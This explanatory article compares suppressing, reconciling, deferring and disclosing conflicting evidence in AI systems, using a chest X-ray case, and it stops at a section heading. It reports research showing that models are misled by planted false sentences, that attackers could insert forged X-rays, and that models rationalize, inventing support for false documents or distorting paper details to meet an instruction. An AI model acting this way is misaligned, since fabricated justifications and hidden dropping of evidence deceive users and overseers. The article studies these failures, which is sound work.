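# Suppressing a conflicting source of evidence instead of making a model reconcile it

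## What it means to suppress a conflicting source

Suppressing a conflicting source means designing an AI system so that, when two of its inputs contradict each other, one of them does not shape the answer. In an example from Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?*, an article about models that take in pictures and text together, a system receives a chest X-ray and its radiology report. The lungs in the image look clear, but the radiologist wrote that there is clear evidence of pneumonia. The designer can have the system look for an answer that fits both inputs or have it answer from only one. The example is useful because the right response depends heavily on why the inputs disagree, and clinicians know a fair amount about how an X-ray and a report come to disagree.

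A source is any input a model can draw evidence from: a document, an image, a sensor, a software tool's output, or the model's own memory of its training. Two sources conflict when they support answers that cannot both be true. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, give this a precise form. They treat each source $K$ as a set $F(K)$ of indivisible factual statements, and define the conflict between two sources as the set of incompatible pairs:

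$$C_{i,j} = \{(\psi_i, \psi_j) : \psi_i \in F(K_i),\ \psi_j \in F(K_j),\ \psi_i \perp \psi_j\}$$

The symbol $\perp$ means that the two statements cannot both be true in the given context. For the X-ray, one such pair is "both lungs are clear" and "there is an infected patch in the right lung". The rest of the report, such as its description of the heart's size, may agree with the image, so discarding the whole report can also discard undisputed statements.

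Omissions are harder to classify as conflicts. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) gives the example of a report that never mentions an effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, although the image shows evidence of one. The report contradicts the image only if the reader takes its silence to mean "no effusion".

Developers make a language model by training a program on a great deal of text until it can predict what comes next, which also lets it write. The model's parametric memory is what it learned in training and can recall without being given a document. The name comes from the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Augenstein (2025) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that this memory can be incomplete or out of date, and that retraining a model to correct it is expensive. A common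 remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model to answer from. A multimodal model accepts input besides text, most often images. The X-ray system therefore has at least three sources: the image, the report, and whatever its model learned about pneumonia in training.

### Four designs for one X-ray

Reconciliation means producing one answer that is supposed to fit all the sources. A reconciling system might answer that the patient has a pneumonia that is now clearing up, or one too recent to show on the image. The model has no grounds for choosing either explanation unless the inputs include more information, such as dates. Because both explanations are medically plausible, a reader cannot tell from the answer whether the model had grounds for it.

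Suppression means removing a source, or reducing its influence, so that it does not shape the answer. The system could delete the report before the model receives it, and answer from the image that there is no sign of pneumonia. It could also delete the image and answer from the report. Choosing which source to suppress requires a separate rule, such as "prefer images to text" or "prefer whatever is newer", and how well the design works depends on how well that rule chooses.

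Suppression can also act either on the input or inside the model. Tang and colleagues distinguish objective conflict, which exists in the inputs and the model's memory, from effective conflict, which occurs at a step where the model relies on incompatible facts. Objective conflict does not always become effective, since a model can receive two contradictory inputs and never use one of them. Deleting the report removes the objective conflict between report and image. Reducing the report's influence inside the model leaves that conflict in place but is meant to keep it from becoming effective.

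Deferral means keeping a source out of the first answer but saving it for a later check, or passing the conflict to a person. For example, the system might answer from the image and then compare its answer with the report, or it might give no answer and send both the image and the report to a radiologist.

Disclosure means telling the user or the overseer that the sources conflicted, where the overseer is the person or system responsible for checking what the model does. It is a different sort of choice from the other three. They concern what happens to the evidence, while disclosure concerns what people learn about it, so it can accompany any of them:

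| Design | Answer without disclosure | Answer with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | The patient has a pneumonia that is clearing up. | The image looks clear but the report describes pneumonia. A pneumonia that is clearing up would fit both. |
| Suppression | There is no sign of pneumonia. | There is no sign of pneumonia in the image. The report describes pneumonia, and the system did not use it. |
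| Deferral | There is no sign of pneumonia. (The system checks the report later, out of the user's sight.) | There is no sign of pneumonia in the image. The report describes pneumonia, and a radiologist will look at both. |

Deferral to a person does involve disclosure to that person, though the doctor treating the patient may still hear nothing about it.

Existing systems do not always fit in one row. *ReCon* (2026) describes several. One trains a model to abstain when the retrieved passages contain conflicting answers, which amounts to deferral if someone then takes over the question. Another, KCR, rewards a model for selecting one coherent side instead of blending the two, which is close to suppression except that the model does the selecting. MADAM-RAG, from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gives each document to a separate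 copy of a model, has the copies debate, and combines the results. This resembles reconciliation, but one aim of the debate is to discard false documents. The system in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* is nearly pure disclosure. An image classifier scores the X-ray for nine possible findings, and a language model compares those scores with the report and flags disagreements for review.

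### Kinds of conflict

Much of the research follows *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, in sorting conflicts by where the conflicting information is. The survey uses "context" to mean everything the model receives after training, including the user's prompt, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and tool output. It defines three kinds of conflict.

A context-memory conflict is between a supplied text and the model's parametric memory. For example, a supplied report might say that pneumonia always disappears from X-rays within a week, while most of the medical text in the training data said it takes several weeks. An inter-context conflict is between two supplied texts, such as reports by two radiologists on the same image. In an intra-memory conflict, the model gives conflicting answers to the same question when the user phrases it differently. It might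 answer "no" to both "Does a clear X-ray rule out pneumonia?" and "Can someone with a clear X-ray have pneumonia?". *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to contradictory information in the training data. Suppression fits this kind of conflict worst because there is no document to remove.

Many AI agents keep notes on past conversations and feed them back into the prompt. Even when these notes are called "memory", they count as context. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore classifies a conflict between an agent's stored memories and its stored procedures as inter-context conflict.

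The survey dealt almost entirely with text and left other media to future work. In *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) define three forms of modality conflict, or conflict between inputs of different kinds, for images and text. In an object conflict, the text mentions something that is not in the image, such as a cat when the picture shows only a dog. In an attribute conflict, the object is in both but its properties differ, such as an apple that is red in the text and green in the picture. In a relationship conflict, the objects match but their arrangement differs, such as when one source puts a cat on the table and the other puts it on the floor. The conflicting text can be the user's question. In one of their examples, the user asks what color the ball is in a photograph of a surfing dog that has no ball in it.

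Under this scheme, the X-ray case is an object conflict because the report mentions an infected patch that the image does not show. The definition excludes the reverse case, such as an effusion that is visible in the image but missing from the report, even though a clinician would want to know about it.

### Causes of conflict

A conflict's location helps a designer choose tools that might work on it, but its cause matters more for deciding what the answer should be. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for search results, and matches each type of disagreement with the response a sensible person would give.

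The most obvious cause of a conflict is a faulty source. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) puts the day-to-day rate of errors and discrepancies at 3–5% of the studies that radiologists report. If the radiologist misread a shadow, the system should disregard that finding, and suppression looks best in this situation. Cattan and colleagues also recommend disregarding misinformation. But sometimes only part of a source is wrong. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a separate category, inferential conflicts, for cases where one flawed step in a line of reasoning leads to a wrong diagnosis. The observations that the reasoning started from may still be worth keeping.

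Sources can also conflict because they were wrongly linked. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* cites at least 67 wrong-patient errors among 1.7 million radiology examinations at one large academic institution. After such an error, the image and the report may both be accurate but describe different people. Dropping either one removes the contradiction, which is the best clue that they were mismatched.

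Two sources from different times can conflict without either being wrong. Signs of pneumonia clear from X-rays by four weeks in about half of cases and by 12 weeks in most, according to *Enhancing Adherence to British Thoracic Society Guidelines for Follow-Up Chest Radiographs*. A January report of pneumonia and a clear April X-ray can therefore both be right. A source is outdated rather than false if it was true when its author wrote it. Cattan and colleagues would have the system prefer the newer source and, optionally, mention the older one. That works if the question is whether the patient has pneumonia now, but it gives the wrong answer if the question is what the patient had in January, for which the older report is better evidence. The older report also affects what to do next, because British guidance recommends a follow-up X-ray at around six weeks for some patients who have had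 pneumonia, partly to catch cancers that pneumonia can conceal.

When a source may be malicious, a system has to do more than decide which source to trust. In *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the radiologist Mickael Tordjman warns that hackers could enter a hospital's network and insert synthetic images to manipulate diagnoses. Unlike a careless colleague, an attacker can study the system's rule and forge images if the system always prefers images to text. Examining the images more closely offers little protection, because neither radiologists nor multimodal models can easily tell the fakes from real X-rays. RSNA recommends verifying where an image came from, for example with a cryptographic signature that the equipment attaches when a technologist takes the image. The system also needs to alert the hospital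 when it drops a forged image, so that someone learns there is an intruder.

Some questions have two right answers. *The definition and classification of pneumonia* records a discussion among editors of a specialist journal who agreed that the field lacks an accepted, widely used definition of the disease. The answer to "Does this patient have pneumonia?" may therefore be yes under a definition based on symptoms and no under one that requires a visible change on the X-ray. Both answers can be true, but they can be mistaken for a conflict when a system compares the "yes" with the "no". Wang and colleagues give the example of asking when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor of the same name in 1956, so a good answer gives both years and leaves out 1998, a false date from a third document. A system that always narrows the evidence to one answer would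 omit a correct year. By contrast, the sources on contested questions, such as whether fasting helps people with diabetes, are incompatible, and Cattan and colleagues want a neutral summary of the debate.

The last cause is a real anomaly, where both sources are sound and the patient is unusual. An X-ray can miss early pneumonia in patients who are dehydrated or have weakened immune systems, as *Diagnostic and Prognostic Roles of Procalcitonin and Other Tools in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* explains. *Paradoxical Acute Hypoxemic Deterioration During Treatment of Bilateral Bronchopneumonia* adds that a CT scan can reveal signs of infection that an ordinary X-ray doesn't show. Suppose the radiologist also had a CT scan and mentioned it only in passing. The disagreement is then informative, and the right response is to keep both sources and investigate. This is also the case where a reconciling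 system's guess of early pneumonia might happen to be correct.

Any of these causes can give the system the same two inputs, a clear image and a report of pneumonia. Telling the causes apart takes other information, such as dates, patient identifiers or a second scan, and Cattan and colleagues note that a system often can't be assumed to know the type of conflict in advance. Human annotators put only 5 of the 458 search queries in their collection under misinformation, compared with 62 under outdated information and 115 each under complementary answers and conflicting opinions or research. Cattan and colleagues chose the queries deliberately, so these counts don't show how often each type occurs naturally. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), which uses the same categories, had to plant false material to study misinformation properly. Still, most of the conflicts in the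 collection were not misinformation, which is a problem for any design that treats every disagreement as a sign that one source is simply wrong.

### The case for suppression and the case against it

The argument for suppression is that a model that has to reconcile a contradiction may rationalize, inventing a plausible explanation that does not reflect what produced its answer. Tang and colleagues warn that fluent rationales often hide the point where reasoning under conflict went wrong. A model that never receives the second source has less to explain, and an overseer can check its answer against the remaining evidence.

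Suppressing a conflicting source is risky because that source may be the right one, whether it is a radiologist's report or a sensor on an aircraft. If the system also drops it without reporting it, the overseer may never learn that there was a conflict to investigate.

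## What language models do with contradictory text

The case for suppression assumes that something goes wrong when a designer leaves both sources in the prompt. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models questions with a written passage and entries from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Roma, place of filming, Colonia Roma). When the passage and the triples disagreed, the models tended to rely on one and ignore the other instead of reconciling them, and often they relied on the wrong one. On questions that either source could answer alone, GPT-5.1 scored 90 out of 100 when both were correct, 68 when the passage was false and 47 when the triples were false.

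If models reliably used the better of two conflicting sources, a designer would have little reason to remove either one. It therefore matters what determines which source a model follows.

### Following the document or the memory

Early experiments on conflicts between a document and a model's parametric memory gave opposite results. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues took passages that contained the answer to a question, replaced the answer with a different name, and found that models ignored the altered passage and answered from memory about 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that argued for a false answer, and models switched to it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to coherence. A passage with one name swapped still contains details that fit the original name, so it reads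 as slightly off, while a passage written from scratch has no such mismatch. Models also changed a great deal in the three years between the studies, so coherence may not be the whole explanation.

A single false sentence is usually enough to make newer models answer incorrectly. Jeripity Venkata tested five of them on 450 questions, placing one false sentence before each question. One such sentence named David Nutter as the director of the film *Supercock*, which Gus Trikonis directed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered the question before receiving the sentence, the rates were 85.1% and 84.0%. Telling the models to use their own knowledge had a larger effect, lowering the rate from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

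A model can be right to follow the document. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina's men, who were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final should accept a prompt that reports the result, but it should also reject a false statement that an attacker has slipped into the prompt. A bare sentence doesn't show which case applies, so a model that follows 99% of such sentences will be right or wrong depending on who wrote them.

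### Fame, plausibility and wording

Models keep the answer they learned in training more often when the fact is well known. Jeripity Venkata used views of a subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how often the subject appeared in training. After giving its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick switched to the false one in 85% of cases for the least-viewed third of subjects and 54% for the most-viewed third. The other four models showed the same trend. This is fairly sensible, since a model is more likely to be right about subjects that appeared often in its training.

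The pattern doesn't hold for every model, though. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu and colleagues on 31 models, using 47,299 prompts that each stated the wrong capital for a country and then asked for the right one. Seventeen of the models were clearly more likely to give the memorized answer for more famous countries. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, fame made almost no difference. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may firmly memorize even obscure countries' capitals, or that their measure of fame, based on general word frequencies, may not match Qwen's training data.

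Some of the paper's other findings are harder to defend as sensible. In Qwen3-14B, changing how the prompt asked for the capital shifted reliance on memory by 95 percentage points (the abstract gives 80 as the largest such shift). In Pythia-2.8B, an older model, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. The same paragraph pushed some other models strongly the opposite way. Later training also had inconsistent effects. On capitals, the Ministral-3 models trained to follow instructions answered from memory 41 points more often than the base versions, while those trained to reason did so 14 points less often. A developer who tests one model with one prompt therefore learns little about which source the model will follow after a small change to either.

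Plausible contradictions mislead models much more often than implausible ones, even when the models are told to ignore the text. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what each model answered from memory, then wrote passages that contradicted those answers with varying plausibility. If a model answered that a boulder had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction would be that Mars's gravity caused them, and an implausible one that a dance party did. They then told the models to answer only from memory. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

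Telling GPT-5.2 to disregard a doubtful document in the prompt had nowhere near the same effect as removing the document. Sun and colleagues also tried the opposite instruction, telling the model to answer only from the passage, and this didn't fully control it either. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than when the passage agreed with it.

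Repeating a passage several times also made models rely on it more, by about as much as adding a written justification for its claims. In tasks that called for both answers, when models still made errors, they tended to favor the answer that appeared more often in the prompt. This is a problem for retrieval systems, because a search can easily return five pages that all copied the same mistake.

The same biases can affect a model used as an overseer. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether answers matched a reference answer. One question asked whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the supplied passage said yes and recommended motor oil. A model repeated the passage faithfully, as the task required, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, instead of judging whether it matched the reference. On 50 graded examples, GPT-4o agreed with people less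 well than people agreed with each other.

### Recency, order and stated reliability

Dates and known faults are better reasons for preferring a source than fame or phrasing. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use them. They simulated a risk score that drifted between 0 and 1 over 16 minutes and asked seven models whether its next value would be above or below 0.5. Each prompt contained two pieces of evidence that pointed to opposite answers, usually the readings themselves and a written summary. In one version of the test, the two covered different periods and the newer one was always right. In another, they covered the same period, but one was visibly defective and the intact one was always right. The defective source was either missing half of its numbers or was a summary with a warning that its observations were incomplete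 or corrupted.

With only the correct source in the prompt, the models almost always predicted correctly. With both sources, they followed the newer one fairly consistently, but most lost more accuracy when they had to go by reliability. Half of a series can still show a clear trend, so the defective numbers may have looked more useful than they were. That may partly explain the loss, but not the errors the models made despite written warnings. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and some dated from 2024, so larger or newer ones may do better.

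Models did worst when the prompt gave observations followed by a forecast that a simulated tool had supposedly made from them. The forecast added no new evidence and was always wrong. Qwen3 and Gemma models still followed it, often with accuracy close to zero, while Llama and Mistral models were misled much less. Accuracy improved when the observations came after the forecast.

In all of these tests, whatever came last in the prompt tended to have more influence. Yang and colleagues found that the first document had more influence when they asked models to summarize conflicting documents. They estimated each document's contribution by measuring how much less likely the summary became without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first document supplied 69% of the total when the documents described different people or things with the same name, though these questions had about three documents each. When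 the documents were shuffled, whichever came first still dominated. The direction may differ because the task was a one-letter prediction in one study and a balanced summary in the other, but neither experiment settles this. In both studies, position affected the result even though it doesn't indicate which source is right.

Models do respond to the name of a source. *Whose Facts Win?*, a 2026 study of source preferences, attributed conflicting claims to different kinds of sources and found that models ranked governments above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media users. They also preferred claims with a named source to claims without one. These preferences are a reasonable rule of thumb, but anyone who writes a document can falsely attribute its claims to a government.

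### Whether the model registers the conflict

A model that follows the wrong source may have failed to detect the contradiction, or it may have detected it and still followed the wrong source. Researchers can look for the difference in the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Yang and colleagues collected hidden states from pairs of inputs, one containing a conflict and the other a consistent version, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random conflicting input above a random consistent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

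The AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle-to-late layers for most of the six types of conflict. Conflicts over dates and shared names became detectable earliest. Misinformation and faulty reasoning became detectable in later layers, probably because detecting them requires world knowledge or several steps of inference. The main analysis used Llama-3.1-8B, and the order was the same in a second model, GPT-OSS-20B.

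That Llama model answered only 19.5% of the questions about date conflicts correctly, its worst result among the three conflict types with a single right answer, even though date conflicts were among the easiest to detect in its hidden states. So at least in this model, the information that two texts conflict seems to be present well before the answer, but the model makes poor use of it. A probe can't show that the model uses the information at all, and it may also pick up superficial differences between the two versions of an input.

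Fouilhé and colleagues looked for the layer at which a model settles on either the memorized answer or the supplied one. They converted the hidden state at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In every family of models, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the layers. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) examines whether a model's written justification mentions the conflict and so makes it visible to the user.

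### Do the explanations reflect the choice?

If a model picks the wrong source, an overseer who has both sources can catch the error. Rationalization, the main worry behind suppression, is harder to notice. It is also difficult to test, because the experimenter needs some independent knowledge of what produced the answer.

Jeripity Venkata (2026) made the most direct attempt in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*. The study tested eight models, counting the same model with extended reasoning on and off as two, on 200 factual questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about very obscure ones. Each of the four prompt conditions included a document containing a false answer. The model reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

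The main test used cases where one model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. In the first, the prompt contained the model's own earlier answer and then a source that contradicted it. In the second, the prompt told the model to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. All 71 of these "flip pairs" came from the obscure questions. Jeripity Venkata deleted phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" from the reasoning, then used a small language model to score how similar the two remaining texts were in meaning. Flip pairs averaged 0.784, which is 96% of the 0.817 average for pairs in which the model gave the same answer both times. Reasoning about unrelated questions averaged 0.140.

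In one pair of responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to give the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, and the false document said he was a politician. In both conditions, the model wrote that Seki was a Japanese amateur astronomer who discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and taught guitar. Under the first condition, it largely accepted the document and suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. Under the second, it concluded that "politician" did not fit its prior knowledge. The pair's similarity score was 0.916.

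The second Seki illustrates what advocates of suppression worry about. The model had no evidence for him, and he appears in the answer only because he makes the document and the memory compatible. He is also believable, since people do share names, like the two Michael Jordans.

The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Most of what the models wrote was background about the subject, which an honest explanation would include whichever way the model decided. The deleted phrases were also the ones most likely to say which source the model had trusted and why. The figure does show that an overseer can't infer the model's choice from the facts it recites. However, the sample is small, with only three flip pairs for one model, and GPT-4o was an exception, since its reasoning did change reliably along with its answers. The comparison also leaves out answers that matched neither source,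 which made up between 22% and 51% of each model's responses on obscure questions. Some of these were new inventions, but many were hedges or answers that gave both possibilities, in which the models were most open about their uncertainty.

A second test in the same study looks for rationalization more directly. Jeripity Venkata searched the answers that followed the document for claims of independent knowledge, such as "I know" or "from my training". For Llama 4 Maverick, the search flagged 15.2% of 363 answers. About 40% of flagged answers turned out on inspection to be false alarms, so the real figure is nearer 9%. For the other seven models, even the uncorrected rates were between 3.6% and 6.2%. In one genuine case, a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, and Llama wrote that it had found a nonexistent village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska.

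Models sometimes invent support for a false document, but this search detected no invented support in most of the answers that followed the document. The study also found that, on obscure questions, a model was more likely to have followed the false document when it rated its confidence lower, and ratings were slightly higher when the model had known the right answer beforehand. The signal was weak, and in Claude it reversed between conditions, but Jeripity Venkata recommends monitoring expressed confidence in preference to the logic of the explanation.

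### Making the facts fit

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily fix the problem, and may change its form. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to list famous journal articles on 25 topics in computer science. The request was deliberately difficult because the best-known work on these topics mostly appeared at conferences or as preprints. A model could either break the journal-only rule by naming the papers it remembered, or follow the rule and misreport the papers.

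With reasoning off or at its minimum, the models mostly broke the rule. About 75% of GPT-5.2's entries and 66% of Gemini's were real papers that had not appeared in journals. Reasoning cut these violations to 13% and 26%, but the reasoning models also altered the details of real papers to make them look like journal articles, for instance by listing a NeurIPS conference paper under a journal published by the IEEE, an engineering society. Niimi puts these distortions at 11–13% of entries and entirely made-up papers at another 11–12%. A real paper with a false journal, volume and page number is harder to spot than a conference paper in a list of journal articles, because someone has to search for it to find the error.

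This experiment set an instruction against the model's memory and included no second source of evidence, so it supports the argument for suppression only by analogy. The prompt also required every field to be filled in and forbade any explanation, which left no way to report that few such articles existed. The experiment does show that pressure to satisfy incompatible demands can conceal a failure that would otherwise be obvious. Reasoning had a mixed effect on overall accuracy, slightly raising GPT-5.2's average authenticity score and lowering Gemini's.

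In *Micro-Act*, Huo, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a pattern they call "over-rationalization", which makes models worse at resolving conflicts between retrieved text and memory. Their remedy keeps both sources and has the model write down what it remembers, compare it with the retrieved text, and split the comparison into smaller ones when the material is complicated. On ConflictBank, a collection of questions with conflicting evidence, GPT-4o-mini answered 2.8% correctly when prompted directly, 17.5% with the best earlier prompting method, and 26.9% with this one. The comparison helped, but the model still answered almost three-quarters of the questions incorrectly.

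### Reconciliation as a skill

The best reply to the worry about rationalization is that reconciling two statements is often right. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, point out that people who meet a contradiction seldom just discard one of the observations. If a friend says he loves French food but avoids the local French restaurant, we suppose he prefers home cooking or can't afford the place. Some courts interpret the clauses of a law as consistent wherever possible. On this view, a model that always discards one side lacks an ordinary part of intelligence.

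They turned this into a test. A model receives two statements that seem to contradict each other, such as "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday", and has to write an explanation that makes them compatible. Here one would be that Cassie's job includes buying coffee for her coworkers. A second model acts as judge. If $p$ is the first statement, $h$ the second, $e$ the explanation, and $M$ the judge's verdict on how one text relates to another, the explanation succeeds when

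$$M(p; e,\ h) = \text{entailment} \quad\text{and}\quad M(p,\ e) \neq \text{contradiction}$$

Under the first condition, someone who read the first statement and the explanation would conclude that the second statement is probably true. The second condition prevents the explanation from contradicting the statement it is supposed to preserve.

Thirteen models attempted 195 pairs, with success rates from 11% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most explanations were consistent with the first statement, but the models had more trouble making the second one follow. Doubling the length of a model's output corresponded to 44% lower odds of success, after allowing for how contradictory people had found the pair. Every model did better with its reasoning mode on than off, so this correlation doesn't show that reasoning hurts. Long attempts may simply be the ones in which the model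 was struggling. The judge was imperfect, although it agreed with two human annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

The test rewards explanations that would reconcile the two statements, whether or not the explanations are true. One that invents coworkers for Cassie passes, though neither statement suggests she has any. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the task as the first half of a process in which a later step would check each hypothesis against evidence. But in a system without that step, a high score would mean that the model is good at producing explanations like the second Tsutomu Seki. Also, on average, only 62% of annotators called the test's pairs contradictions, so many were probably compatible all along. By contrast, an X-ray and a report from different patients have no true reconciliation, and skill at reconciling them would do harm.

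Some evidence suggests that the skill is useful elsewhere. When Chan and colleagues trained a small model on the task, its accuracy on a set of murder mysteries rose from 38% to as much as 43%. Zhao and colleagues had models list every answer that either source supported, with an explanation for each, before choosing one. When the knowledge graph was misleading and the question needed both sources, GPT-4o scored a fifth higher with this method than with a prompt that only warned of possible conflicts. Having to explain each side before choosing one seems to have helped.

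### The missing comparison

An experimenter could test the argument for suppression directly by asking a model the same questions with both sources present and with one removed, then counting the invented explanations in each case. None of these studies does that. Carletti and colleagues included prompts with a single source, but they measured only which of two letters the model chose, so there were no explanations to examine. Jeripity Venkata had the models' answers from before they saw any document, but those answers included no reasoning. Huo and colleagues compared ways of prompting a model that had both sources. No known experiment makes the comparison, so the claim that removing a source reduces rationalization is untested.

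The result is hard to predict. Llama probably would not have put The Hague in Nebraska without the false document. But Niimi's models invented journal articles when they had only their own memory to draw on, and removing one document does not prevent a model's memory from conflicting with the next. A fair experiment would also have to include questions where the removed source was correct, because a model that has lost the right document may write a faithful explanation of a wrong answer.

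## When dropping a source beats combining it

It is easier to say when a designer should drop a source if the sources give numerical readings, because a statistician can specify how often each one goes wrong and by how much. Suppose two thermometers, A and B, hang in the same water tank and read 10 and 20 degrees. When a thermometer works, its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, so about two-thirds of its readings fall within a degree of the true temperature.

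The usual way to combine such readings is a precision-weighted average, which gives more weight to sources with smaller errors. This is a basic form of fusion, or combining several sources into one estimate. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the readings and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ their standard deviations, the estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_A/\sigma_A^2 + x_B/\sigma_B^2}{1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\sigma_B^2}$$

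For readings of 10 and 11, the formula gives 10.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is more precise than either thermometer alone. For 10 and 20, it gives 15. Neither reading supports 15, since a working thermometer is off by 5 degrees or more in fewer than one in a million readings. The standard deviation is still about 0.7, because it doesn't depend on the gap between the readings. The formula assumes that both thermometers work, however much they disagree.

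### Allowing for a fault

Now suppose that A fails 1% of the time and B fails 5% of the time, independently of each other. A failed thermometer shows a random number between 0 and 100, and the true temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. To find out what probably happened, the designer multiplies how often each combination of faults occurs by how likely it makes the two readings. If both thermometers work, the likelihood of readings that differ by a gap $g$ is

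$$\frac{1}{100} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi}}\, e^{-g^2/4}$$

If either has failed, the likelihood is $\frac{1}{100} \cdot \frac{1}{100}$ whatever the gap. The first expression is much larger when the gap is small, but it shrinks very quickly:

| What happened | Before the readings | After 10 and 12 | After 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 94.05% | 99.4% | about 6 in a billion |
| Only B failed | 4.95% | 0.5% | 83% |
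| Only A failed | 0.95% | 0.1% | 16% |
| Both failed | 0.05% | under 0.01% | 0.8% |

Averaging is right when the thermometers read 10 and 12. When they read 10 and 20, the designer should believe A, though this carries a 16% chance of dropping the only thermometer that works. The designer should switch from averaging to believing A at a gap of about 4.9 degrees, where a fault becomes as likely as no fault. Making both faults ten times rarer raises this threshold only to 5.8 degrees, so a designer can detect a fault without knowing the fault rates precisely.

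How much dropping B helps depends on how heavily large errors count. An answer of 10 has a 57% chance of being within a degree of the truth, while 15 has a chance of about 1 in 5,000. But if the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best answer is 11.9, the probability-weighted average of the possibilities. Its root-mean-square error is 5.8 degrees, compared with 6.1 for 10 and 6.6 for 15. Dropping B still beats averaging, but not by much, because 10 is badly wrong in the 16% of cases where B was the sound source. Suppression suits problems where an answer between the two sources is useless much better than problems where the main concern is avoiding a large error.

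### Sources with heavy tails

Statisticians often get the same effect by changing the shape of the error curve, without dividing sources into working and broken ones. The bell curve has light tails, which make large errors extremely improbable, so when two readings are far apart, the estimate falls between them to avoid a very large error in either. A heavy-tailed curve allows for an occasional wild reading, so the estimate can stay near one source and the other can be treated as an outlier.

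Suppose A's errors still follow the bell curve but B's follow a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1 degree, which has a similar hump and much thicker tails. If A reads 10 and B reads 12, the most probable temperature is 11. If B reads 20, it is 10.2, and if B reads 60, it is 10.04, whereas two bell curves would have given 35. B has less influence the further it is from A, and there is no threshold at which the model drops it.

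Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 found conditions under which a model rejects a conflicting source in this way as the sources move further apart. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, reviewed the results that followed and warned that they fell far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use. Later work has filled some of the gap. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) gives a shorter proof for outlying data points in regression, where a model fits a line or a similar relationship to data. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, covers the case where the data are sound and the conflict comes from the prior, the information the analyst brought in beforehand. Gagnon also wants a heavy-tailed prior to give much the same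 results as an ordinary one when there is no conflict, since otherwise the protection would make routine analyses worse in order to help in rare cases.

Researchers want to use earlier clinical trials to strengthen a new one, but the earlier patients may have differed in some way that matters. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi recommend heavy-tailed priors because the analysis automatically discards the old information when it is irrelevant. Light-tailed priors, which they say "may be called 'dogmatic,'" don't discard it.

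The tails also determine which source the model rejects. In the thermometer example, it rejects B because the designer gave B the heavier tails, and so assumed in advance that B was more likely to be badly wrong. If both thermometers have Cauchy errors and read 10 and 20, the model gives two equally probable temperatures, near 10.1 and 19.9. For some other quantities, such as the spread of a set of measurements, a rejected source can keep some influence on the estimate however large the conflict becomes.

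### Whether two signals share a cause

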